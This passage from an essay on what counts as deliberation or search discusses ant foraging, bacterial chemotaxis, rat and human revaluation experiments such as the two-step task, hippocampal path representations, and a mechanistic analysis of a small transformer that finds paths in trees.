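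In a foraging ant colony, the proposals are the paths that single workers or small groups take. The workers evaluate the quality and quantity of the food they find, then lay chemical trails and touch other workers, which draws more ants to the better sources. Soon dense lines of ants are carrying food home. This process is faster than a climbing plant's search, partly because ants can smell food from a distance and so start with better proposals. Recording a good route with a trail also takes far fewer resources than growing a stem.

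No individual ant has to compare anything for this to work, so the colony could deliberate even though its members only react. Sourbut also gives the opposite example of traders who buy in a cheap market and sell in an expensive one. Each trader may plan every deal, but their combined effect is only to push the two prices closer together, which he classes as a reaction. Whether a system deliberates therefore has to be judged separately at each level.

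### Swimming bacteria

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by chemotaxis, movement guided by chemicals. It swims in a fairly straight line for about a second (a run), turns on the spot for a moment (a tumble), and sets off again in a more or less random direction. Receptors on its surface respond to substances such as the amino acid aspartate. Inside the cell, slower chemical changes act as a record of the concentration over the last few seconds. When the concentration is higher now than in that record, a tumble becomes less likely and the run lasts longer.

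This is enough to move the cell up the gradient. Suppose it can only swim up or down the gradient, at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds on the way up and 1 second on the way down. If half its runs go each way, an average pair takes it 30 micrometres up and 20 down, so it gains 10 micrometres every 2.5 seconds without ever choosing the upward direction. The cell compares concentrations at different times, not different places, so if the concentration rises everywhere at once, it tumbles less for a while even though no direction is better than any other.

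The simplest reading is that this is a reaction. The cell compares two concentrations, but they aren't courses of action, and the outcome is one response, a higher or lower chance of tumbling. To get a deliberation out of it, one has to look at several runs together. Each tumble then proposes a direction, the run tests it, and a longer run promotes it, much as a tendril tests a route. In a footnote to *Deliberation Everywhere*, Sourbut suggests that bacterial "twitching" may involve basic deliberation of this kind. (Biologists generally use that word for crawling on a surface, but the argument fits swimming too.)

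The definition doesn't specify how long a moment of decision lasts, so it allows both readings. The reaction seems to be the better reading, because the cell keeps no record of the directions it has tried. If a chance tumble interrupts an excellent run, the cell takes another heading at random instead of returning to the previous one. By contrast, a tendril keeps hold of the support it has found, and a trail preserves the ants' best path.

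*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* (Desmond, 2023), a draft paper in the philosophy of biology, applies a different idea of deliberation to the same bacterium. Desmond holds that an organism deliberates when it weighs several goals and reaches a decision that nothing had settled beforehand. His example is a gazelle that hesitates as a lion approaches. The gazelle has evolved drives to feed and to flee, but evolution may not have settled which should win at this distance, with this much hunger and no other water for miles.

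*E. coli* also receives conflicting signals. One type of receptor attracts it to the amino acid serine and repels it from another, leucine. A second type attracts it to aspartate and repels it from certain metal ions. The receptors sit together in arrays, where the state of one can change the output of the whole array. When their signals favor opposing movements, the bacteria pause. Desmond asks whether the cell itself is responsible for how the pause ends, or whether natural selection has "pre-decided" it.

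The cell might be favoured by the fact that its attraction to a substance is only loosely related to how much that substance helps it grow, and by the layout of its arrays, which may be peculiar to each cell. However, natural selection can explain the attraction to serine and aspartate, which do little for growth but indicate nutrient-rich surroundings. Chemotaxis also has other functions, such as expansion into new environments, so a poor match with growth doesn't show that evolution left the attraction undetermined. Desmond lists the evidence that would bear on a verdict but declines to give one.

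Even if that evidence favoured the cell, it wouldn't show that the cell compares courses of action. An array could just add up its inputs, so that an attractant and a repellent of equal strength cancel out. Individual quirks don't show comparison either, since two thermostats with different manufacturing faults also behave differently. Desmond's standard is also too strict, because it counts weighing goals by a fixed rule as calculation rather than deliberation, which would exclude the search in the prize game. He wants to know whether a choice belongs to the organism or to natural selection, which is a separate question from whether the organism compared any alternatives.

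### Trials in the world and trials in a model

Sourbut's definition counts any program that scores a fixed list of actions and takes the best as deliberating. He accepts that programs trained by reinforcement learning to choose from such a list qualify "in a very basic way". The cache and a program that stores only one cached value per button also qualify, though neither meets the stricter definition.

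Other cases are harder to place. An image classifier computes a score for "cat", "dog" and every other category, then returns the category with the highest score. Sourbut treats most systems of this kind as reactions because they produce a single idea, but he allows that the classifier's last stage could be called a deliberation. By the same reasoning, a language model deliberates over its whole vocabulary each time it writes a token, because it gives every possible token a probability.

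The definition also counts trials in the world. Ants discover what is at the end of a path by walking there, so the colony compares observed results rather than predicted ones. In the terms of the prize game, the trail they leave is a cache. Suppose an experimenter removes the food from the end of a well-used trail. The scent at the nest is unchanged, so the next ants should still set out along the trail, and the colony would fail a revaluation test at that choice. Traffic dies down only as returning ants stop renewing the trail.

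Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* offers one way to sort these cases. Demski was responding to a definition that counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possibilities for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. This excludes a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without any such search, but Demski points out that it also excludes much more powerful things, such as plants.

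In his terms, a selection process can generate any candidate, get a score for it and try another, and only the final output matters. A control process follows a single path through the world, and every move along it counts. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which uses sensor readings to steer towards its target. *Control vs Selection*, a later essay on the same distinction, suggests a selection counterpart, a device that can teleport someone to any point in space and back until they find the target. The missile's alternatives are only paths it might have taken, so someone has to imagine them before comparing them.

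Selection and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller because it plays one game and cannot take back a move, but it may run a selection process over thousands of imagined positions before each move. Demski suspects that selection and control are more two ways of analysing a system than two kinds of system. Natural selection is hard to analyse either way, because it tries out many variants but each generation has to start from what the previous one left.

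John Wentworth, in *search in territory vs search in map*, thinks it is more useful to ask where the candidates are. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that doesn't exceed a reference weight. They can search in the territory by comparing each rock with the reference on a balance, discarding those that are too heavy, and keeping the heaviest of the rest so far. Or they can search in a map by weighing every rock on a scale, entering the weights in a spreadsheet, going through the list in the same way, and then fetching the winning rock. Both searches use the same algorithm, so you can't tell from the algorithm alone which kind of search it is.

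A map takes effort to make, but it can serve for tasks its maker never had in mind. Wentworth calls it a capital investment. Suppose you have a hundred rocks and only a balance. A good sorting method can put them in order in at most 573 weighings because, as several commenters pointed out, it doesn't have to compare all 4,950 pairs. After that, each new reference weight takes at most seven weighings, because every weighing halves the part of the list that could contain the answer. With an unsorted pile, each reference weight takes at least a hundred. By the seventh reference weight at the latest, sorting first has taken fewer weighings in total.

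Searching the territory has the advantage that less can go wrong. With the balance, one has to trust only the balance, whereas a spreadsheet may contain a typing error, the scale used to fill it in may drift, or the winning entry may be matched to the wrong rock.

One commenter objected that a map is itself a physical thing, so the two searches differ only in where they store information. This is true, but where the trial happens matters a good deal for deliberation. A cart that tests a route on its map can quickly reject it before driving it, whereas a cart that tests the route by driving has already taken it by the time it learns the result.

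Another commenter suggested that a thermostat might be searching a map so abstract that it leaves out almost everything. Cached values could be described the same way, since they store only the totals, without the routes. Telling a cache from a planner therefore also requires checking what the system compares.

| System | Candidates | Where it tries them | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One | Nowhere | Nothing |
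| Ant colony | Several paths | World | Food already found |
| Program with cached values | Fixed list of actions | Nowhere | Stored totals |
| Predicting heater control | On and off | Model | Predicted temperatures |
| Search in the prize game | Four routes | Model | Predicted prizes |

All of these except the thermostat deliberate in Sourbut's sense, but only the last two do so in the stricter sense.

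A sceptic could object that the entries in such a table depend on the observer. An ant colony is also an enormous number of molecules, and nobody has to describe some of their movements as proposals. Sourbut concedes that any such description hides detail and involves some choice, but he argues that a good one lets us predict counterfactuals, meaning what would happen if things were different. The foraging description lets us predict what will happen if somebody puts food in a new place or moves some of the ants. It should hold in many places on Earth, though not on the surface of the sun, where the description of the things as ants would fail too.

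This justifies describing a colony as a forager without tracking every molecule, but it doesn't always show which of two descriptions at the same level is right. "Turns the heating on below 20 degrees" and "compares on with off and picks the better" predict the same switching in an ordinary room. To tell them apart, a tester needs a case where their predictions differ, such as connecting the switch to a cooler. A device that compares the options would reverse its choices as soon as it was given a corrected model, while the thermostat would go on cooling a cold room.

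### Why nobody agrees on what search is

Biologists have also had trouble defining "search". Hutchinson, Stephens and colleagues (2012), in *Searching for Fundamentals and Commonalities of Search*, report that a group of mostly behavioural biologists could not agree on a one-sentence definition. They settled for a list of components: a functional goal, uncertainty about where the goal is, changes of position adapted to finding it, and often a rule for when to stop. "Position" can include the time of day or the focus of attention. They also expect a search to take several steps, with later choices using what earlier ones revealed, so a single choice between options doesn't count, which excludes the program with one cached value per button.

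Their list classifies several of Sourbut's examples differently. He considers natural selection a standard case of deliberation, but Hutchinson and colleagues hesitate to call it search because it has no searcher and no well-defined goal. They have no such doubts about a computer program that imitates natural selection to design turbine blades. A mechanical thermostat may lack the uncertainty that search requires. A bacterium that follows a gradient to its source can be searching even if it never stops, but an organism that always found the target this way would be more like someone walking straight to something they can see. They conclude that recognising a search may require knowing the mechanism and how well it performs.

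The problem is more pressing when looking for search inside a neural network. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) observe that familiar search algorithms generate candidates, evaluate them and use the results to refine the set. A process that reduces 2ᴺ candidates to one does *N* bits of optimization, so choosing one of the four routes in the prize game takes two bits. They ask where the bits come from, and humans often get them without listing candidates.

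One source of bits is a compressed description of the problem. Chess masters remember a familiar group of pawns as a single unit, so they have far fewer arrangements to consider. Their advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Another source is constraints. Someone planning a long trip knows it will probably involve booking a flight and getting to an airport, whatever the destination. Similarly, a chess player can look for threats that any good plan must deal with.

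A network that searched like this might never represent a complete plan that it later rejects. Its candidates might be threats or parts of a problem, represented in a form researchers don't expect. A probe trained to find candidate moves could then find nothing, and NicholasKees and janus warn that researchers could conclude little from such a failure about whether the network searches. They suggest looking for a part of the network that represents the target separately from the mechanism that searches for ways to reach it. A general-purpose search has to accept different targets, and so does a search that breaks a problem into smaller ones, each with its own target.

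A broader definition would include such cases, but it would also include too much. People readily call at least three different procedures search. One generates options at random, keeps the best and generates more like them. Gradient descent holds a single option and keeps altering it. Binary search, which is how people find a name in a printed phone book, starts with every option and discards half of those left at each step. To cover all three, search would have to be defined as something like a process that uses its input and background knowledge to produce options, which may be actions, outcomes or points in between, and keeps producing new sets from old ones until a single action is left. Almost any network that turns an input into an action could fit that definition on some reading, so it gives researchers nothing specific to test.

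A more modest approach is to look for the substeps of a search, such as generating options, evaluating them, comparing them and eliminating some. These substeps are more tightly defined than search as a whole. A researcher who found one could use it to look for others, or check when each appears during training. Substeps can still be ambiguous, since merging two options looks the same as modifying one and eliminating the other. Finding a single substep is also weak evidence of search, because even the cache evaluates its two buttons.

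## Rats and people in revaluation experiments

A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects food and wants it, or because pressing in this box has produced food before. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson calls an action goal-directed if it depends on representations of the action's outcome and of that outcome's current value. A habit is a direct connection between a stimulus, such as the sight of the lever, and an action. Rewards strengthen the connection until the stimulus alone can produce the action. Because a habit reflects only past rewards, and not what the animal now wants or believes the action will do (*Instrumental Actions*, lecture notes), revaluation tests can expose it.

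### Making the food unpleasant

Outcome devaluation is a revaluation test that lowers the value of an outcome. *Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons*, a study of inflammation and habit learning in rats, uses a typical procedure. Rats first learn to press a lever for sucrose solution. They then drink sucrose freely, away from the lever, for 30 minutes a day on three days. Each day, half the rats get an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill, and the other half get harmless salt water. The amount they drink shows whether the first group has come to dislike sucrose. Finally, the experimenters return the lever for ten minutes and count presses without delivering any sucrose.

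None of the rats has pressed the lever and received sucrose it disliked. A rat that represents both the link from lever to sucrose and the sucrose's new value can combine them and press less from the start. If a rat has only a cached value for pressing, nothing has lowered that value, so the rat should press as much as the rats that had salt water.

The test has to omit the food because food delivered during the test would add new experience to the cache. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, rats with an aversion to their food pressed the lever as much as the others while no food came. When the food returned, one group of the rats with the aversion cut back, as one would expect if an unpleasant result now followed each press. During the unrewarded test, the rats with the aversion also visited the food tray less often than the others, so the aversion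 had carried over to the test box even though their pressing did not reflect it.

Illness might also make a rat less active in general. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version with two levers that controls for this. Each lever earns food of a different flavour, and the experimenters devalue only one flavour. A general drop in activity would reduce pressing on both levers, whereas a rat that knows which lever gives which flavour will favour the lever for the flavour that was not devalued.

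If a rat passes the devaluation test, its choice depends on what the lever produces, but it may not have planned in the strict sense. The successor representation in the prize game also switched buttons when *a*₁ lost its value. Devaluation is therefore better at ruling out a simple habit than at establishing deliberation.

Christopher Adams and Dickinson used devaluation with rats in the early 1980s, which raised the question of how longer training affects behaviour. Akam and colleagues summarise later research as showing that newly learned actions are sensitive to devaluation, but that extensive training can make them insensitive under certain conditions. Many researchers interpret this as a shift from model-based to model-free choice. Damage to some brain regions disrupts the sensitive pattern and damage to others disrupts the insensitive one, which suggests that partly separate circuits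 produce them.

Sensitivity to devaluation depends heavily on the conditions. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, five rats worked for sucrose and five for grain pellets, and the two groups pressed at similar rates during training. The experimenters devalued each food by letting the rats eat their fill of it before the test. Over three tests, the rats working for sucrose became insensitive to devaluation, while those working for pellets did not. The groups were tiny, but the result illustrates how rats with similar training records can differ in what controls their pressing.

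*Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* reports that devaluation did not reliably reduce pressing in rats that worked for sweetened alcohol on an interval schedule, in which a press is rewarded only after an unpredictable delay (*P* = 0.53). Devaluation did reduce pressing in rats that worked for plain sucrose on the same schedule (*P* = 0.026), and in rats that earned sweetened alcohol after an unpredictable number of presses (*P* = 0.039). But neither of these groups differed significantly from the first when the researchers compared them directly (*P* = 0.25 and 0.16), so the results don't establish that the effect of devaluation depends on the drink or the schedule.

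In people, experimenters can change an outcome's value just by announcing the change. *Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa* describes the slips-of-action task, in which people learn which response to a picture earns which outcome. They are then told that some outcomes now lose points, and they have to withhold the responses that lead to those outcomes. A slip may come from habit, but it may also mean that the person has forgotten which outcome goes with which picture. Several attempts to turn people's goal-directed responses into habits through long practice have failed, so the shift seen in overtrained rats may not be a general consequence of repetition.

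### The two-step task

Devaluation changes an outcome's value once, and the informative period is short. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, wanted a task in which outcome values varied continually, so that every choice would provide evidence. A few changes turn the prize game into their task. Left now opens box A on 70 per cent of trials (a common transition) and box B on the other 30 per cent (a rare one), while Right does the reverse. The player then picks one of two prizes, which pays a coin or nothing. Each prize's chance of paying drifts slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so the player has to keep learning.

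Suppose a player presses Left, and box B opens and contains a prize. A player who relies on a cached value for each button will then favour Left, because pressing it led to a reward. A player who plans will learn that B contains something worth having and switch to Right, because Right is the better way to reach B.

To put numbers on this, suppose both programs start with the better prize in each box valued at 0.5 and the worse one at 0.25. The cache also values each button at 0.5. After a coin, each program moves the relevant value halfway to 1. After no coin, it moves it halfway to 0. If the better prize in B pays, its value rises to 0.75, and the planner calculates

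Left = 0.7×0.5 + 0.3×0.75 = 0.575

Right = 0.3×0.5 + 0.7×0.75 = 0.675.

The cache raises the value of Left to 0.75 and leaves Right at 0.5. The table lists all four possible results of pressing Left and taking the better prize.

| After pressing Left | Cache | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| A opens (common), coin | Left 0.75, Right 0.5: repeats | Left 0.675, Right 0.575: repeats |
| A opens (common), nothing | Left 0.25, Right 0.5: switches | Left 0.325, Right 0.425: switches |
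| B opens (rare), coin | Left 0.75, Right 0.5: repeats | Left 0.575, Right 0.675: switches |
| B opens (rare), nothing | Left 0.25, Right 0.5: switches | Left 0.425, Right 0.325: repeats |

Real choices are noisier than this, so researchers compare how often people repeat their first choice in each of the four situations. Only the coin affects how often a cache repeats its choice, so researchers treat it as a sign of planning when a rare transition reverses the coin's effect.

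Daw and colleagues scanned the brains of seventeen healthy adults while each completed 201 trials. The buttons were boxes marked with Tibetan characters, and participants had two seconds for each choice. They knew that each button led mainly to one pair of prizes, but had to learn which pair.

The participants behaved like a mixture of the two programs. A reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice (*p* < 10⁻⁸), but its effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare (*p* < 0.00005). Of the 17 people, 14 reliably showed the simple effect of reward, 10 reliably showed the dependence on transition type that indicates planning, and 7 showed both. Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that used a weighted combination of values from a cache and a planner. The median weight was 61 per cent for the cache and 39 per cent for the planner, with a lot of variation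 between people. The same mixture appears in more recent work, such as *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025).

The scans suggested that the two systems are not entirely separate. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, tracks reward prediction errors, the differences between the reward a person expected and what they got. This signal reflected both the cached values and the planner's, although researchers had associated it with model-free learning, which ignores the transition probabilities. It reflected the planner's values more strongly in people whose choices also did so. Daw and colleagues suggest that predictions from a model may help to train the cached values. A habit could then store a planner's recommendations for later use without further planning, much as the 2,401-row table stored the results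 of a search.

Practice doesn't seem to make people rely much more on stored responses in this task either. In *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control*, 33 healthy adults trained on the task, and their balance between stored responses and planning stayed much the same.

### Strategies that imitate a planner

The two-step task barely rewards planning. Akam and colleagues simulated a cache and a planner with the best settings for each, and the cache won on 55.8 per cent of trials and the planner on 55.7. A player that chose at random would win half the time. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reached the same conclusion from its own simulations. People tolerate this, but an animal that gains nothing by planning may just keep pressing one button, so researchers who work with animals have changed the task to increase the reward for good choices.

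Akam and colleagues examined one such version. The common transition happens 80 per cent of the time, and each box holds only one prize. One prize is delivered 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these chances swap every 50 trials. The planner now wins on 64.9 per cent of trials and the cache on 59.4 per cent. But the cache also begins to show the planner's signature, although it never uses the transitions.

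An analysis that looks only at successive trials makes the cache appear to respond to the transition. A press is correct here if it usually opens the better box. When the cache strongly favours one button, that button is usually correct, and one more trial seldom changes which button it favours. A correct press leads to either a common transition with a reward or a rare one without in 0.8×0.8 + 0.2×0.8 = 80 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for an incorrect press. Those two results are therefore a sign that the cache already strongly favoured one button, which is why it tends to repeat its choice.

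Other researchers had proposed correcting for this by adding a term for whether the last choice was correct. When Akam and colleagues added it, the cache's choices no longer showed the signature of planning, but the planner's still did. When the chances of reward drifted instead of swapping, the term also had to reflect how much better the correct choice was. In the original task, the false signature was too weak to cast doubt on the results in people. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) gives more examples of small design changes that make model-free programs look like planners.

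The correction doesn't help with two other strategies that Akam and colleagues built. One of them, which they call reward-as-cue, treats the result of the last trial as a signal for the next press. It ends up with four rules:

- coin in A: press Left
- coin in B: press Right
- nothing in A: press Right
- nothing in B: press Left

This is a four-row lookup table that model-free learning can acquire. After a Left press, it makes the same choices as the planner in all four situations above. It works because Left usually opens A and Right usually opens B, so the program can choose a button based on where a reward appeared, without predicting where either button leads. It can keep the same rules when the prizes swap, and it outperforms an ordinary cache in the modified task.

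Reward-as-cue depends only on the most recent trial. A planner's estimates build up over many trials, so older rewards also affect its choices, though less the further back they are. A tester can therefore tell the two apart by checking whether rewards from several trials back affect the current choice.

The other imitator, latent-state, doesn't have this weakness. It assumes that one box is currently good and the other bad, and keeps an estimate of the probability that A is the good one. One coin in A raises the estimate from 50 to 80 per cent, and a second raises it to about 94. It also allows for a small chance that the boxes have swapped since the last trial. It then mostly presses Left if A is probably good and Right if B is. This program infers which box is probably good, but it doesn't evaluate an action by predicting its result. Akam and colleagues compare it to a commuter who has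 learned which route works best in the rush hour and which at other times, and so only has to work out what time of day it is.

The latent-state program won about as often as the planner, and looking at earlier trials did not clearly separate their choices. Akam and colleagues could still tell the programs apart by fitting both models to the simulated choices, since the model that generated each set of choices fitted it best. But they had ten sessions of 10,000 trials for each program, whereas a person in the original task plays about 200 trials. Animals and people may also mix strategies, and no model will match them exactly.

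This objection has less force against Daw and colleagues' result than against many animal experiments. Their players knew roughly how the task worked and had only 200 trials in which to learn that rewards in one place predict the right first press, whereas trained animals have thousands. *Lasting dynamic effects of the psychedelic 2,5-dimethoxy-4-iodoamphetamine ((±)-DOI) on cognitive flexibility* describes 82 mice whose choices reflected both rewards and transitions in a task with fixed transitions and swapping rewards. An imitator can do well in that kind of task, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the mice planned. Long training may also lead people to replace planning with rules that imitate it. Akam and colleagues discuss evidence that, after extra practice, people keep making planner-like choices even while a demanding second task occupies them.

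Akam and colleagues propose reversing the transitions from time to time, so that Left mostly opens B. A coin in A then no longer always means "press Left", and fixed rules based on where rewards appear stop working. A planner only has to update its transition model. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* uses a version in which an explicit cue marks each reversal. Cues make the reversals easier to follow, but they also help an imitator. If the cue shows which arrangement is in force, eight rules are enough, compared with four when there are no reversals. Without a cue, imitation is still possible but harder, because the imitator has to infer both where the rewards are and where the buttons lead, and learn what to do in each combination.

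### Planners that look habitual

Planning can also be mistaken for stored responses. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) argue that people who plan with an incorrect model of the task can look partly model-free. If so, the 61 per cent that Daw and colleagues attributed to the cache may include some planning.

Akam and colleagues' simulations show one way this could happen. Their simulated planner kept updating its estimates of where the buttons lead, although the true probabilities never changed. It behaved like an ordinary planner if it updated slowly, but when it gave a lot of weight to the latest transition, its choices depended more on the reward itself and showed less of the planner's signature.

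The trial worked through above shows why. The player presses Left, B opens, and the prize pays out. Suppose the planner then raises its estimate of the probability that Left opens B from 0.3 to 0.86, four fifths of the way to 1. Left is now worth 0.14×0.5 + 0.86×0.75 = 0.715, which is more than Right's 0.675, so the planner presses Left again. An observer who assumes the planner knows the true transitions will count this choice as evidence for a cache, even though the planner compared the predicted results of both buttons.

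People might also plan in larger units than the experimenter expects. Someone who chooses "Left, then the upper prize" as a single sequence may repeat the whole sequence after a win, including the first press, even if the transition was rare. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* examines this possibility.

Reversing the transitions doesn't solve this problem, and could make it worse by encouraging people to think any odd result means the arrangement has changed. A better remedy is to explain fully how the transitions work, including why rare ones happen, and check that people understand before they play. Experimenters cannot do this with rats, so a rat that seems partly habitual may just have the wrong model of its box.

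### New rewards and new routes

Neither devaluation nor the two-step task distinguishes a planner from a successor representation, which stores long-run predictions of later situations separately from the values of those situations. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) designed experiments to distinguish the two.

In the first experiment, 58 people played twenty games. In each game they watched sequences of three steps and learned which starting point led to the larger reward. They then saw only the later steps. In some games the rewards at the two ends had swapped, and in others the rewards stayed the same but the links from the middle steps to the ends had swapped. Both changes made the other starting point better by the same amount. The players then said which starting point they preferred, without having revisited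 either one.

As in the prize game, a planner should adjust equally well to both changes, while a successor representation should adjust only to the swapped rewards. A cache of values should adjust to neither, because the players had no new experience of the starting points.

People adjusted more to swapped rewards than to swapped links (*t*(57) = 2.89, *p* < 0.01). They still adjusted to swapped links much more than in control games where nothing changed (*t*(57) = 9.05, *p* < 0.001), and they took longer to answer. A mix of cached values and planning doesn't predict the difference between reward and link swaps, because adding the cache weakens the response to both equally. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine a successor representation with some model-based planning, and perhaps do more of the slower planning when the links change.

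A pure planner could produce the same difference if it learned new rewards faster than new links. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) includes simulations of such a planner, with learning rates of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for links. After the planner sees a change once, its estimate has moved 90 per cent of the way to the new value for a reward and 30 per cent for a link. After it sees the change three times, the figures are about 99.9 and 66 per cent. In the first experiment, Momennejad and colleagues found no sign that people learned the new rewards sooner than the new links, which counts against this explanation.

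In their second experiment, players chose their way through the rooms of a castle, and they also adjusted better to new rewards than to new links. The experiment included a further change, called policy revaluation, that tests the slow-learning planner more directly. The rewards changed so that players would have to take a different door in a later room, much as the rise of *b*₁ changed the best choice at box B. A planner that learns rewards quickly should adapt, since only rewards changed, but a successor representation built on the old habits should not.

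The prize game showed that such a representation can pass this test if its training included enough mistakes. To account for this, the researchers in the 2026 study examined how policy revaluation performance in 130 low-risk drinkers related to how often each person had tried the worse path while learning.

### Paths in the rat's hippocampus

Recordings from a rat's brain can show whether the rat represents a path before taking it. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, neurons called place cells fire when the animal is at particular locations. A researcher who has recorded where each cell fires can then infer a location from the activity of many cells, which is a readout test. The inferred location sometimes differs from the rat's actual location.

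When rats come to a choice point in a maze, they sometimes pause and look back and forth. Psychologists in the 1930s named this vicarious trial and error, guessing that the rat was trying out the options in thought (Redish, 2016, *Vicarious trial and error*). At other times rats run straight through as if they had already decided. They pause most while they are learning a task.

Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded from part of the hippocampus as rats made such decisions. The location they decoded from the neural activity swept ahead of the animal, down one path and then the other. The sweeps formed coherent paths and went forwards more often than backwards, so they were unlikely to be noise. By the tests described earlier, this is good evidence that rats represent candidate paths, including ones they don't take.

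Later work found that rats can represent possible paths without a long pause. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found activity that alternated between two upcoming paths at 8 hertz, or eight cycles a second. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain’s ‘GPS system’ toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation became stronger as rats approached the decision point, but it did not appear to directly control which path they chose. The alternation could supply options to a process that compares them, but it could also occur even if nothing uses it.

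Other recordings tie hippocampal activity more closely to the choice. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2021), researchers could decode a rat's upcoming turn while the rat was still on the part of the maze that both routes share. But a rat that had already settled on "left" out of habit would give the same result. *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats* (2022) reports that activity in the start box favoured the correct goal when rats then chose correctly. When rats chose wrongly, the researchers could decode neither the correct goal nor the one the rat went to. This links the representation to success, though distraction or forgetting the goal might disrupt both the activity and the choice without one causing the other.

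Altamira-Camacho, Lopez-Hidalgo and colleagues (2026) found in *Hippocampal CA1 neuronal ensembles efficiently discriminate routes during foraging- and homing-like task* that neurons in the mouse hippocampus distinguish overlapping routes as the animals look for water. An animal needs to tell such routes apart whether it is planning a route or repeating one it remembers.

These recordings don't show whether the rat evaluates the paths it represents, or whether that evaluation determines its turn. Silencing the hippocampus would not settle this, because a rat that then chose badly might simply be lost. A better experiment would devalue the food at the end of one path while the rat is away from the maze, then record its first return to the choice point. If the rat deliberates, it should represent that path, register the food's new value and turn the other way. The experimenters would also need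 to alter the representation of one path during the pause, leave the rest of its neural activity alone, and see whether the rat's choice changed as it would if the rat were planning. Such a precise change is difficult in a living brain but much easier in an artificial network.

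## A small transformer that finds paths in trees

Researchers can read and replace any activation in an artificial network. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) did both to a network that finds paths in trees, in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*. The network is a tiny transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, with six layers and 1.2 million weights.

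A tree here is a set of numbered nodes joined by edges. One node, the root, is at the top, and every other node is joined to exactly one parent above it. In a binary tree, no node has more than two children. A node without children is a leaf. Each of Brinkmann and colleagues' binary trees has 16 nodes and 15 edges. The network receives the edges in shuffled order, each as a parent followed by its child, and then a goal (always a leaf) and the root. It has to write out the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. Where a node has two children, its own edges don't show which child leads to the goal, so the network has to use edges further down the tree to choose the next node. It has to make each choice in one pass through its six layers, without writing out intermediate steps.

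Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network on 150,000 trees. They calculated the number of possible trees as 16! × *C*(15), or about 2 × 10²⁰, where *C*(15) is the number of shapes, 9,694,845. This formula counts a tree again if its children appear in a different order. Counting only which nodes are children of which gives about 3 × 10¹⁷, so the network trained on roughly one tree in two trillion. It then wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 trees it had not seen. A table of whole answers would have lacked an entry for almost all of them. A good rule of thumb might still have worked, so the researchers had to find out what the network was computing.

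### Climbing from the goal

A transformer moves information between positions in its text through attention. In each layer, an attention head compares the contents of each position with those of earlier positions and copies information from the ones that match best. This network has one attention head per layer.

Suppose the tree looks like this, with letters for the node numbers:

```
A  (root)
├── B
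│   ├── C
│   │   └── D
│   │       └── E
│   │           ├── F
│   │           │   └── G
│   │           │       └── H  (goal)
│   │           └── L
│   └── K
└── J
```

The network has to determine whether to write B or J first. In layer 1, it copies each parent into the position of its child, so the position of H in the pair "G, H" now holds the whole edge. It also copies the goal, H, into the final position, where it will produce its answer. In layer 2, the head at the final position attends to the edge that ends in H and copies its parent, G. In layer 3, the head at that position attends to the edge that ends in G and copies F. Each layer after the first moves one edge up the tree, and there is only one way up because each node has only one parent.

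One of the six layers goes on joining up the edges, which leaves five for climbing. Five climbs from H reach C, and the network still can't tell whether C lies below B or below J. But the same layers have also been climbing from other nodes, at positions whose own contents the network no longer needs, such as the commas between edges. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. Here is how one of them could help:

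| After layer | Final position | A comma |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | D |
| 2 | H, G | D, C |
| 3 | H, G, F | D, C, B |
| 4 | H, G, F, E | D, C, B, A |
| 5 | H, G, F, E, D | D, C, B, A |
| 6 | Joins the two stretches at D | |

The joined path runs from H up through B to A, so the network writes B. It then repeats the process to choose the node after B.

The starting points of these extra climbs don't depend on the goal, because the goal comes after the edges and the commas can attend only to earlier tokens. Each register position tends to start from the same node number across trees. Position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6, but it starts elsewhere if node 6 is a leaf or hasn't appeared in the list yet.

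### Evidence for the climb

Probe results supported the first step. Brinkmann and colleagues scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of a probe's detections that are right with the share of cases it catches, and equals 1 for a perfect probe. The score for identifying the edge from a child's position rose from 0.11 before layer 1 to 1.00 after it. The score for reading the goal at the positions where the network writes the path rose from 0.03 to 1.00. Another probe, applied to the register positions after layer 4, scored 0.93 at recovering the stretches of path that the researchers expected to find there.

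The researchers tested whether the network uses the climb with causal scrubbing, a strict form of activation patching. If the head in layer 4 only supplies the node three edges above the goal, its output on one tree should work equally well on any other tree with the same node in that position. They swapped outputs between such trees, and the network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the first four layers still fitted this description, but swapping the outputs of the last two made the network confidently wrong, so those two layers must do something else when the goal is far away.

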